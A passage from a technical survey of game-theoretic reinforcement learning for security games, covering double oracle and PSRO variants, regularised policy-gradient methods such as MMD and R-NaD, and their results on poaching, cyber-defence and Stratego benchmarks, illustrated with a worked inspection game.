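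When both sides see the full state, a learner can avoid the chase altogether. Michael Littman's minimax Q-learning, from 1994, stores a value $Q(s,a,b)$ for every pair of simultaneous moves, $a$ by one player and $b$ by the other. After each move it shifts the stored value towards

$$r+\gamma\,\mathrm{val}\big(Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{val}$ is the equilibrium value of the small zero-sum table of moves at the next state. Ordinary Q-learning has the player's own best move in that place, which depends on what the opponent happens to be doing at the time.

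In the inspection game, the learner would first find the table for two periods and one inspection, whose value is 1/3. Whenever the inspector then inspects at the start of the full game and the attacker waits, the target for that entry is $0+1/3$, the same as in the hand calculation. The target doesn't depend on either player's current policy, so the estimates don't cycle, provided that both players keep trying every pair of moves in every state. The method requires storing a table of all move pairs and solving a small game at each update, which is feasible for an inspector with two choices but infeasible for four officers moving together. Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman introduced in 2003, extends the method to payoffs that are not strictly opposed. A table may then have several equilibria with different values, so the learner needs a rule for choosing among them.

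Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, adapted this approach to network defence. One network takes in both sides' observations and outputs the full table of values. The program solves the table for an equilibrium and trains each side's policy network, which receives only that side's observations, to imitate the solution. To keep training steady, the value targets use the players' current policies instead of the equilibrium. This choice gives up some of the independence that makes minimax Q-learning stable.

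A player can also learn the wrong policy by imitating solutions that rely on information it lacks. Suppose an intruder is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Guarding the right door earns 1, guarding the wrong one earns 0, and calling for backup earns 0.9 wherever the intruder is. A guard who can see the intruder never calls for backup. A guard who can't see the intruder but imitates that solution picks a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.9 from calling. Xie and colleagues tested their defender only against one scripted attacker. The defender's reward improved over training and then levelled off, with a large spread between games. Because they didn't test it against a best-responding attacker, we can't tell from this result how close the policy came to an equilibrium.

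Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, avoid best responses in a simpler, one-shot version of the city game. The defenders place roadblocks and the attacker picks a route, neither seeing the other's choice. The method relies on the principle used to solve the inspection game by hand, that a player who mixes several actions at an equilibrium must find them equally good. It adds a small bonus for randomness, which ensures that every action gets some probability, and defines a loss that is lowest when all of a player's actions have equal value. Training lowers this loss directly while gradually shrinking the bonus.

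A city has too many routes for a network to list them all, so the method builds a route one junction at a time and multiplies the probabilities of the choices. To avoid settling too early on one attractive action, it draws an action at each step, sets it aside, draws a second from the rest and trains on the second. In a test without this rule, training got stuck at a worse solution.

On graphs of 64 junctions, with up to about 20,000 attacker routes, the tree-based method came about as close to equilibrium as an earlier version that lists all the actions, and it did so faster. Both did far better than a method that repeatedly trains best responses by reinforcement learning. Zhuang and colleagues attribute that method's weaker results to errors in its best responses that build up from round to round. On a graph of 10,000 junctions, the listing version could not learn, and the tree-based method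 still beat the best-response one. These results don't carry over directly to a chase, because the one-shot game doesn't let officers react to each turn the fugitive takes.

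## Growing a pool of strategies by repeated best responses

Fictitious play gives every past best response the same weight, including the early ones, which only had to beat an untrained opponent. Double oracle also keeps the past best responses, but decides how often to play each one by solving the small game in which they are the only strategies. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published it in 2003. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, follows the same procedure but uses reinforcement learning to find the best responses. Wang and colleagues used this procedure to produce their poaching networks, and much current work on network defence uses it too.

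### The loop

Each side starts with a pool of one or more policies. A round then has four steps:

1. The program plays every defender policy in the pool against every attacker policy many times and enters the average payoffs in a table.
2. It solves the table as a one-shot game. The solution gives each side a mixture, meaning a probability for each policy in its pool.
3. It trains one new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's mixture.
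4. It adds each new policy that beats its own side's current mixture, and stops if neither does.

Step 3 searches all policies in the game, not only those in the pool. If an exact search finds nothing better for either side, the two mixtures are by definition a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Exact double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, because the number of pure policies is finite and every round before the last adds at least one. In PSRO the search is a training run, which may miss a better policy, so when PSRO stops, it shows only that the learner found no improvement.

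After training, the defender draws one policy from its mixture before the game and follows it to the end, so PSRO, unlike NFSP, has to keep every network the defender might draw.

### Double oracle on the inspection game

Write 13 for the schedule that inspects in periods 1 and 3. The inspector then has three schedules: 12, 13 and 23. The attacker needs only three plans. Its early plan is to strike in period 1. Its middle plan is to strike in period 2 if the inspector was present in period 1. Its late plan is to strike in period 3 if the inspector was present in both earlier periods. When the condition for a plan fails, the inspector can cover every remaining period, so the attacker never strikes. The attacker's gains are:

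| Schedule | Early plan | Middle plan | Late plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 13 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the inspector's pool holds only schedule 12 and the attacker's only the late plan.

| Round | Inspector's pool | Attacker's pool | Inspector's mixture | Attacker's best payoff against it | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | late | 12 always | 1 | 23 |
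| 2 | 12, 23 | late | 23 always | 1 | early |
| 3 | 12, 23 | early, late | 12 with 1/3, 23 with 2/3 | 1/3 | 13 |
| 4 | 12, 13, 23 | early, late | 13 with at least 1/2, otherwise 23 | at least 1/2 | middle |
| 5 | 12, 13, 23 | early, middle, late | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1/7 | none |

The final mixture is the equilibrium, but the inspector's exploitability doesn't fall steadily along the way. It rises between rounds 3 and 4, even though the inspector gains a useful schedule. Against the two plans in the attacker's pool, schedule 13 is never worse than 12 and sometimes better, so the inspector drops 12 and relies on 13. Schedule 13 leaves the second period uninspected, but no plan in the pool attacks then. The attacker's value in the small game therefore falls from 1/3 to 0, while the inspector's exploitability in the full game rises from 4/21 (0.19) to at least 5/14 (0.36).

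Chance also affects progress, because best responses can tie. In round 1, schedules 13 and 23 were equally good answers to the late plan. If the inspector had added 13 first and 23 later, the attacker's best payoff would have gone 1, 1, 1/3, 1, 1/7, leaving the inspector as badly off in round 4 as at the start.

In a game this small, running one more round fixes the problem. In a large game, each round takes hours or days of training, and the designer has to stop when time runs out. More training can therefore leave the defender with a worse policy, and this won't show in the payoff table.

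### Choosing the mixture against everyone

The setback in round 4 happens because step 2 tests the inspector's schedules only against attacker plans already in the pool. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, instead choose the mixture of pooled policies with the best worst-case result against all opponent policies in the full game. A bigger pool still contains every mixture the smaller pool offered, so the worst case can never get worse. With the same five inspector pools as in the table, the attacker's best payoff would be 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/7 and 1/7.

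The paper's example game has three moves. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and every other pair draws. When both players know only the first move, the amounts they could gain by deviating add up to 2. Double oracle then adds the second move and plays it every time, which raises the total to 4. The anytime method plays the first move with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which lowers the total to 4/3. In a nine-move version of this game, ordinary double oracle became more exploitable in every round except the last.

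However, choosing a mixture against every possible opponent requires searching the full game. Anytime PSRO approximates this by training a network as a best response to the current mixture while shifting the mixture towards the pooled policies that do best against that network. Because the network never quite catches up with the changing mixture, exploitability tends not to rise from one iteration to the next, but this is no longer guaranteed.

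McAleer and colleagues found that the anytime version of PSRO reached lower exploitability than PSRO on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and about the same exploitability on Leduc hold'em, with much steadier results. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO needed roughly five million episodes to get back down to the exploitability of a randomly initialised policy, while the anytime version stayed below that level throughout. With table-based learners on Leduc, both methods finished with far higher exploitability than counterfactual regret minimisation would reach. A weakness specific to the anytime version is that it can get stuck at high exploitability unless each new best response differs from those already in the pool, which reinforcement learning does not ensure.

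Other variants raise a policy's weight a little whenever it does well, rather than solving the table exactly. They usually reset all the weights to be equal when they add a new policy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the pool from the start. This takes one calculation, because a policy's total past payoff equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average past play. If two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the new mixture is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each policy 1/3.

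In tests on matrix games, small poker games and a short Goofspiel, this worked best when the program also discounted the reconstructed history, since the full history can put too much weight on a few policies. The theorem behind the method bounds only the gains of policies already in the pool, so the inspector could not have relied on it for a warning in round 4.

### How many rounds it can take

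In practice, double oracle often stops long before the pool holds every policy, and tens or hundreds of rounds have produced strong play in very large games. However, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the algorithm is not guaranteed to finish this quickly.

The main example is a contest to name the bigger number. Both players choose a whole number in secret, and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. At equilibrium both players choose the largest number allowed. Suppose both pools start with only 0. The best response to 0 is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. Both players then play 1, the best response to that is 2, and each round adds the next number to the pools.

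Suppose the players enter their numbers as 20 binary digits, one per time step, without seeing each other's choices. The game then needs only a few dozen states, but it has about a million numbers, so double oracle needs about a million rounds. Throughout these rounds, the value of the small game stays at 0 and a best response gains 2, so neither figure shows a designer any progress until the end. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much, since the expected number of rounds still doubles with each extra digit.

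The theorem is strongest for games like this one, in which the players do not see the full state. For fully observed games and tree-shaped games, the proofs assume that double oracle breaks ties in the least helpful way. In the fully observed tree game, double oracle avoids the slow path if it adds only responses that bring a real gain. Security games hide information, so the strong version could in principle apply to them, but no one has shown that a realistic patrol or intrusion game behaves like the number contest.

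One way around the problem is to build the small game from single actions instead of whole policies, so that a player can combine the opening of one policy with the ending of another. Extensive-form double oracle does this, and the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. However, *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that the total number of samples can still be exponential in the worst case, because the method halves its error tolerance each time it reaches it, and each halving quadruples the work needed to solve the small game. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) instead adds randomised policies to the pool. This would suit the inspector well, because a single policy that inspects with probability 3/7 and then 1/3 would replace the whole mixture of schedules.

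Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that the choice of mixture is part of the problem. For any rule that chooses the mixture using only payoffs inside the pool, they construct a game on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add practically every policy first. On some of these games, a rule with access to all payoffs would need at most two more additions than the number of policies the equilibrium uses.

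Their remedy is to train several candidate responses in each round, each against a different mixture. For every candidate, the program estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that candidate joined the pool, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. A single network plays all the candidates, taking the opposing mixture as input, which limits the extra training. With the same amount of simulated play, the method reached lower exploitability than earlier PSRO variants on several benchmark games, none of which was a security game.

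### DeDOL and the poachers

Wang and colleagues' 2018 system, DeDOL, trains a deep Q-network as each best response. On their larger maps, plain PSRO finished only four rounds in three to five days. They identified three reasons why plain PSRO makes poor use of those rounds, and changed the loop to address each.

PSRO usually starts from randomly initialised networks, and Wang and colleagues note that a best response to a very weak policy can be very weak itself. DeDOL therefore starts from two hand-written rules. Its first poacher takes a random walk that favours promising directions. It moves in direction $k$ with probability proportional to

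$$\exp\big(w_p\bar P_k+w_iI_k+w_oO_k\big),$$

where $\bar P_k$ is the average chance that a snare succeeds in that direction. $I_k$ and $O_k$ mark whether footprints enter or leave the cell on that side, and the weights $w$ set how much each consideration counts. Wang and colleagues showed wildlife experts the behaviour that different weights produced and used the version the experts found most reasonable. The first ranger heads for the edge of the map in a random direction, walks along the edge until it finds footprints, and follows them. To beat this rule, a poacher has to lay a confusing trail.

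A best response to one particular mixture may also do badly against anything else. In DeDOL, the opponent plays its equilibrium mixture most of the time but, with probability $\alpha$, picks a policy from its pool uniformly at random. The program then checks whether the new network is also an improvement against the unmodified mixture. If neither side's network passes, it retrains both without the random play, and it stops if they fail again. On the 3 by 3 maps, Wang and colleagues computed the ranger's payoff against an exact best-responding poacher for several values of $\alpha$:

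| Share of random play | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals spread at random | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Animals in clusters (Gaussian) | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

They settled on 0.15. Some random play clearly helps on the clustered map, but the scores are noisy. What appears to be the same configuration scored 0.64 here and 0.75 in the main experiment, so differences of 0.1 mean little.

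Finally, the poacher may enter from several places, and it is hard to train one ranger network to handle all of them. DeDOL therefore first runs separate copies of the loop, called local modes, each with a fixed entry point. These train in parallel and learn faster because the poacher is more predictable. DeDOL then combines the resulting networks into one pool and continues on the full game.

The main experiment compared three versions of DeDOL with plain PSRO, the sweeping rule and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Scores are the ranger's expected reward, and the numbers in brackets are how many rounds each method finished.

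| Map | Sweeping rule | Plain PSRO | DeDOL, full game only | DeDOL, local modes then full game | DeDOL, local modes only | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 random | −0.04 | 0.65 (16) | 0.73 (16) | 0.85 (10 + 2) | 0.71 (20) | 1.01 |
| 3 by 3 Gaussian | −0.09 | 0.52 (16) | 0.75 (16) | 0.86 (10 + 2) | 0.75 (20) | 1.05 |
| 5 by 5 random | −1.91 | −8.98 (4) | −1.63 (4) | −0.42 (4 + 1) | −0.25 (5) | none |
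| 5 by 5 Gaussian | −1.16 | −9.09 (4) | −0.43 (4) | 0.60 (4 + 1) | −2.41 (5) | none |
| 7 by 7 random | −4.06 | −10.65 (4) | −2.00 (4) | −0.54 (3 + 1) | −1.72 (5) | none |
| 7 by 7 Gaussian | −4.25 | −10.08 (4) | −4.15 (4) | −2.35 (3 + 1) | −2.62 (5) | none |

CFR performs best on the small maps but cannot run on the large ones. On those, plain PSRO does far worse than the sweeping rule, which takes a few lines to write. After four rounds, PSRO had not recovered from its random start.

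Much of DeDOL's lead over plain PSRO therefore comes from the starting rules. On the 7 by 7 Gaussian map, the sweeping rule gave the ranger a score of −4.25, and four rounds on the full game raised it only to −4.15. Local modes helped more, bringing the score to −2.35, but they are risky without the final stage on the full game. On the 5 by 5 Gaussian map, the version that used only local modes did worse than the sweeping rule. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the poacher's best response to a ranger trained for one entry point is to enter by another.

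The large-map scores need some caution because each is the highest among all the rounds, which protects against the setbacks seen in the inspection game but also favours lucky measurements. The poacher is also a trained network, not an exact best response, so every score might be lower against a stronger one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of rounds is far from convergence. They dropped the policy gradient method they had tried for the best responses because it learned an average of all the possible sweeping routes.

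### Training a defender against a pool of attack rules

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to a game about stealthy takeovers. A defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can flip the resource to take control, check who controls it, or do nothing. Flipping loses 2 points, checking loses 1, and each time step in control earns 1. A game lasts 100 steps. Neither player notices a takeover until it flips or checks.

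Their method, Flip-PSRO, changes both the pool and the mixture. The attacker pool consists of five hand-written rules, such as flipping every fourth step or flipping in bursts. The program draws the attackers that the defender finds hardest more often, rather than using an equilibrium mixture. It counts a game as won if the defender holds the resource for a target share of the time. Cadet and colleagues compared the Flip-PSRO defender with specialists, each trained against a single rule, and with a defender trained against the five rules one after another. They also tested the defenders on seven variants of the rules outside the pool.

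| Defender | Reward against the five rules | Time in control | Reward against unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist for each rule | 40.0 | not given | not given |
| Best hand-written defender | 13.8 | not given | not given |
| Trained on one rule after another | 23.2 | not given | 14.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, attackers equally likely | 25.8 | 60.5% | 27.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, 50 per cent target | 31.1 | 76.3% | 32.3 |
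| Flip-PSRO, 70 per cent target | 27.4 | 81.1% | 20.1 |

Training on all the rules together accounts for most of the gain against unseen attackers. Equal weights raise the reward from 14.2 to 27.2, and favouring the hard opponents adds another five points. A higher control target can hurt transfer, since the 70 per cent target produced the least transferable of the three Flip-PSRO defenders. The unseen attackers closely resemble the training rules, with a different interval or burst length.

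In this experiment the attacker never learns, so there is no basis for calling the result an equilibrium. Cadet and colleagues also tried adding earlier copies of the defender to the pool, with a much smaller penalty for checking. The defender's reward against the five rules then fell. The network had learned to check constantly and flip as soon as it lost control, and two copies of it played to a stalemate. Training may have failed, or equilibrium play may earn less against predictable opponents than a strategy tailored to them. Distinguishing the two would require training an attacker against the finished defender, and the paper reports no such test.

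### Best responses on large networks

On a computer network, most of the computation in a best response goes into choosing which device to act on. Each action names a device and an operation, and scoring every action on thousands of devices takes too much time and memory. Lanier and Vorobeychik work with CyGym, a simulator in which an attacker takes over devices and a defender with a partial view of the network responds. Their system, MetaDOAR, adds a filter before the learner in step 3 and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

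The filter scores each device's relevance from a description of the device and a summary of the current situation. The learner may act only on the highest-scoring devices. The default number of these is the base-10 logarithm of the network size, rounded up, so on a network of 10,000 devices the learner considers four. The program also stores the Q-values it computes and reuses them when nearly the same situation comes up again. It discards a stored value after a limited time, or when the device or one of its neighbours changes.

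Lanier and Vorobeychik bound what the filter can cost. If throwing out actions never loses more than $\Delta$ in Q-value at any single decision, the total loss is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this is $100\Delta$, and it does not measure $\Delta$. The bound also leaves out errors from reusing old Q-values.

MetaDOAR had the highest score at every network size from 10 to 10,000 devices. With 1,000 devices it earned 0.14 per device, compared with 0.07 for the same learner without the filter, and with 10,000 it earned 0.010 compared with 0.006. Each figure comes from only two runs. With ten devices the scores varied so much that MetaDOAR's 51.5 was not distinguishable from another method's 50.0.

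The score is the players' average utility in the equilibrium that the program found, which is a poor guide to security. The paper describes its game as zero-sum, but in a zero-sum game the two sides' utilities always average zero. A nonzero score fits the later description by Lanier and colleagues, who treat CyGym as a game in which the two sides' payoffs are not opposite. In such a game, a higher average means that the trained policies earn more in total, but the defence could still be easy to exploit. Lanier and Vorobeychik also report that the payoff at 1,000 devices levelled off after about three rounds, although a payoff can stay flat indefinitely while the pool is far from an equilibrium, as in the bigger-number game.

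### Simulating only the payoffs that matter

In September 2026, Lanier and colleagues addressed step 1, which requires many runs of the simulator for each entry in the table. The other steps are faster, since solving the table takes milliseconds and computing a best response takes one training run. With 21 policies on each side, the table has 441 entries. Lanier and colleagues' method, regret-weighted payoff sampling, simulates a few of them and predicts the others.

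The predictions come from a group of small neural networks trained on every payoff the program has simulated, in this and earlier rounds. Disagreement among the networks indicates that a prediction is uncertain. The program also solves many randomly perturbed versions of the estimated table to see which policies an equilibrium is likely to use. It scores each missing entry by multiplying the likely weight of its two policies by the uncertainty, then simulates the entry with the highest score. Occasionally it must simulate a random entry instead, because the networks can fail to distinguish two policies that earn very different payoffs.

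A standard result says that an equilibrium of the estimated table is also an approximate equilibrium of the true table, and that neither side can gain more than twice the largest error anywhere. For a method that leaves unimportant entries inaccurate on purpose, this is far too pessimistic. Lanier and colleagues prove that only errors against policies the opponent actually plays can hurt. If the attacker plays policy $j$ with probability $q_j$ and the defender's payoff estimates have errors $\Delta_{ij}$, the defender can gain no more than

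$$2\max_i\sum_j q_j\,|\Delta_{ij}|$$

by switching to another policy in the pool. Suppose the errors are 0.5 against a policy that the attacker plays 2 per cent of the time and 0.03 against all the others. The standard bound is 1, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, so it says nothing. The weighted bound is about 0.08.

So simulation can be limited to the entries that involve at least one policy in play. With 21 policies a side and two in play on each, these are 80 of the 441 entries. The number grows when the equilibrium uses more policies. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers among battlefields, each side used 12 policies and the count rose to 360.

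In the main test, the pools grew from 3 to 14 policies a side over twelve rounds, and the program could simulate 5 per cent of the table in each round. Lanier and colleagues averaged the results of 16 runs.

| Method | Simulated games | Exploitability, constructed test game | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Search that checks the least exploitable pairs first | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
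| Random entries | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

On the constructed game, the method matched full simulation with a third as much simulation; its small lead was within the noise. On Blotto, full simulation was clearly better, as expected from the count of 360 entries. Predicting the missing payoffs produced 62 per cent of the gain over random sampling, and choosing which entries to simulate produced the other 38 per cent.

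On CyGym, both the method and a version that picked entries at random but kept the predictions reached their lowest exploitability after simulating a single new entry. The scoring rule mattered more in a new game whose network consists of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert with planted instructions. It needed one new entry there, while random choice needed four. In a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated new entries tied.

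For the two main cyber games, Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability within a fixed pool of six or seven policies per side, for which the program already had most of the payoffs. Neither these tests nor the bound covers an attacker policy that is missing from the pool, and the inspector did badly in round 4 because of such a policy. The method reduces the work in step 1, but the quality of the pool still depends on step 3.

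## Policy gradients with regularisation

Fictitious play and PSRO both produce a mixture of past policies, which requires storing a second network or a growing pool of policies. Another family of methods uses the simplest form of self-play, in which both sides learn at once by policy gradient, and adds a penalty for being too predictable. If the penalty is strong enough relative to the size of the learning steps, the current policy itself converges (last-iterate convergence), and the defender can deploy it directly.

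### Why a penalty stops the cycling

In the inspection game with two periods and one inspection left, gradient learners circle the equilibrium in widening loops because nothing in a player's own payoff slows it down. Now suppose that each player also earns a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$. With two actions, entropy is 0 for a certain choice and reaches its maximum of 0.69 for a coin toss. The number $\alpha$ is the temperature. If the inspector inspects with probability $p$ and the attacker strikes with probability $q$, the best replies become

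$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1-3q)/\alpha}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{(3p-1)/\alpha}}.$$

Against an attacker who strikes half the time, an inspector without the entropy bonus always inspects. With the bonus at a temperature of 0.5, it inspects with probability 0.73. Its reply then changes smoothly as the attacker's strategy changes, and the bonus damps the cycles in self-play.

The idea goes back to *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat et al., 2020), which showed that a standard family of learning rules, applied without a penalty, keeps returning close to where it started, even in sequential games with hidden information. With suitably changed rewards, the same rules converge to a slightly shifted equilibrium.

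### Magnetic mirror descent, term by term

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, turned the idea into a simple update called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). In each situation, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_t(a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

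- $\mathbb{E}[Q_t(a)]$ rewards actions that do well against the opponent's current policy.
- $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, which the paper calls the magnet.
- $\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$ penalises moving far from the current policy in one update. A small step size $\eta$ makes this penalty large.

The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, measures how far the action probabilities $\pi$ are from $\rho$. It is zero when they are equal. If $\rho$ gives every action the same probability, penalising the KL divergence is the same as adding an entropy bonus, up to a constant.

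With two actions and a uniform reference, the update has a short form. Let $\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log odds of inspecting and $d$ the amount by which inspecting beats holding back. Then

$$\ell_{t+1}=\frac{\ell_t+\eta\,d_t}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

Suppose the inspector inspects with probability 0.9 and the attacker strikes half the time, so that $d=0.5$. With $\alpha=\eta=0.5$, the log odds fall from 2.20 to $(2.20+0.25)/1.25=1.96$, and the probability of inspecting falls to 0.88. Inspecting is the better action, but the regularisation towards even odds outweighs its advantage. Without regularisation, the probability would rise to 0.92.

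The next table shows the results when both players use this update. The last column gives the change per step in their distance from the resting point, in log odds, once play is close to it.

| Temperature $\alpha$ | Step size $\eta$ | Inspector settles at | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | nowhere | grows by 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | shrinks by 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | nowhere | grows by 0.4% |
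| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | shrinks by 0.8% |

The third row fails because a temperature of 0.1 is too weak for such large steps. Sokota and colleagues proved that MMD converges exponentially fast if $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff, here 1. Their proof covers one-shot games, and sequential games if the update works on whole sequences of moves. A policy network instead updates its probabilities separately in each situation. Their theorem did not cover such updates, but these also converged in their tests, and *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) cites a recent proof that covers them.

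### The price of the penalty

Regularisation shifts the inspector's probability away from its equilibrium value of 1/3. At a temperature of 0.5, the two best-reply equations give $p=0.466$ and $q=0.311$. An attacker who knows this waits and gains 0.466, so the inspector's exploitability is about 0.13. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces $p$ to 0.359 and the exploitability to about 0.026.

Both players' bonuses contribute to the error. At $p=1/3$ the attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting, so its bonus pushes it towards striking half the time. The inspector responds by inspecting more often, which discourages striking, until the two effects balance. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that with a fixed reference, MMD's exploitability never reaches zero, however long it trains.

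One remedy is to lower the temperature during training, and the table shows why the step size has to fall with it. In games small enough for tabular methods, Sokota and colleagues found that this version of MMD did about as well as CFR, or better. CFR+, a refined form of CFR, did best.

### What PPO already had

PPO, the method behind many reinforcement learning systems, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]+\lambda H(\pi),\qquad r=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)},$$

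where $A$ is how much better the action did than the policy's average and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well, raising it above 0.6 brings no further reward within that update. The clip therefore does roughly the job of MMD's step penalty, and the entropy bonus $\lambda H$ does the job of the pull towards a uniform reference.

Rudolph and colleagues noted this resemblance and asked why PPO had such a poor record in games with hidden information. Sokota and colleagues had reported that PPO, with its software library's default settings, did not reliably become less exploitable with training, while MMD did. One likely reason is that MMD's good results used a larger entropy bonus than is usual in single-player problems, where a learner has little reason to stay random. A researcher who tuned PPO near the usual values would not have tried the settings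 that work.

### Moving the reference policy

A second remedy keeps the penalty strong and moves the reference. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), from Perolat's group at DeepMind, does this in rounds. It changes each player's reward to

$$r-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}+\alpha\ln\frac{\pi'(b)}{\rho'(b)},$$

where the primed policies and the action $b$ belong to the opponent. The last term returns to each player whatever the other one pays, so the game stays zero-sum. The learners then settle at the resting point of the changed game, that point becomes the new reference, and the next round begins.

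In the inspection game, with a uniform first reference and a temperature of 0.5 throughout, the rounds end as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | 0.466 | 0.369 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.334 |
| Attacker strikes | 0.311 | 0.267 | 0.291 | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Attacker's best payoff | 0.466 | 0.369 | 0.374 | 0.390 | 0.359 | 0.334 |

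The bias disappears because the pull vanishes only at an equilibrium, where a player already at its reference incurs no penalty and neither player can gain by changing strategy. The pair of strategies gets closer to equilibrium every round, and in the later rounds the distance shrinks by about 40 per cent each time. The inspector's exploitability rises in rounds 3 and 4 because the pair spirals inwards, and the inspector's probability overshoots its equilibrium value on the way.

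A lower temperature would shorten the sequence of rounds. At 0.1, each round would remove about 85 per cent of the remaining distance, but the learners would need far more steps to settle within a round. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off.

### Stratego

Perolat and colleagues built R-NaD into DeepNash, a program for Stratego. Training updated the reference policy after a fixed number of learning steps, whether or not the current policy had fully converged. The network gives every action some probability, so it occasionally blundered. The team removed these blunders by setting very small probabilities to zero.

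DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and ranked third on the site. It beat eight older programs in at least 97 per cent of games. Sokota and colleagues, who later built a rival program, argue that the Gravon opponents were well below the best human players and didn't know they were playing a fixed policy that they could study. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9.

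Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated human player. It lowers the penalty and the step size together during training. When they lowered the penalty too cautiously, the program stayed weak. When they lowered it too fast, the program improved quickly but then lost its randomness, after which it learned little and was often easy to exploit. Ataraxos used 163 million games and less than $8,000 of computing, compared with about 5.5 billion games and, by their estimate, at least $3 million of computing for DeepNash.

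The 20 games against the champion are fairly good evidence of robustness, because he knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned money for each win and draw. But a human looking for weaknesses is not a best response, and nobody can compute exact exploitability in a game of this size.

During play, Ataraxos also searches before each move. It samples likely identities for the hidden pieces, plays candidate moves forward with its own network, and uses the results to make one more MMD update. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the penalty for moving away from the trained policy was removed, the rating dropped to 1,733, much worse than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the search exploits quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

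Straka and colleagues also trained their generals program through policy-gradient self-play, with win or loss as the only reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18.

### Choosing a better reference

A uniform reference policy pulls towards every action equally, including useless ones. Suppose ten actions are each worth 1 less than the best one. At a temperature of 0.5, each of the ten gets $e^{-2}=0.135$ times the probability of the best action, so the player makes a bad move 57 per cent of the time. A ranger has a similar problem, because most sequences of steps lead nowhere worth patrolling.

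*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier et al., 2026) replaces the uniform reference with a slowly moving average of the network's own weights, so the reference stops pulling the policy towards bad actions as the policy learns to avoid them. The researchers tested it on a rock-paper-scissors game in which the player must walk across a grid to the square for its chosen move before time runs out, or forfeit. PPO with a uniform reference and a steadily falling bonus learned nothing for about 7 million steps, while EMAgnet converged within 2 million. On ordinary rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs, the methods ended up about equal.

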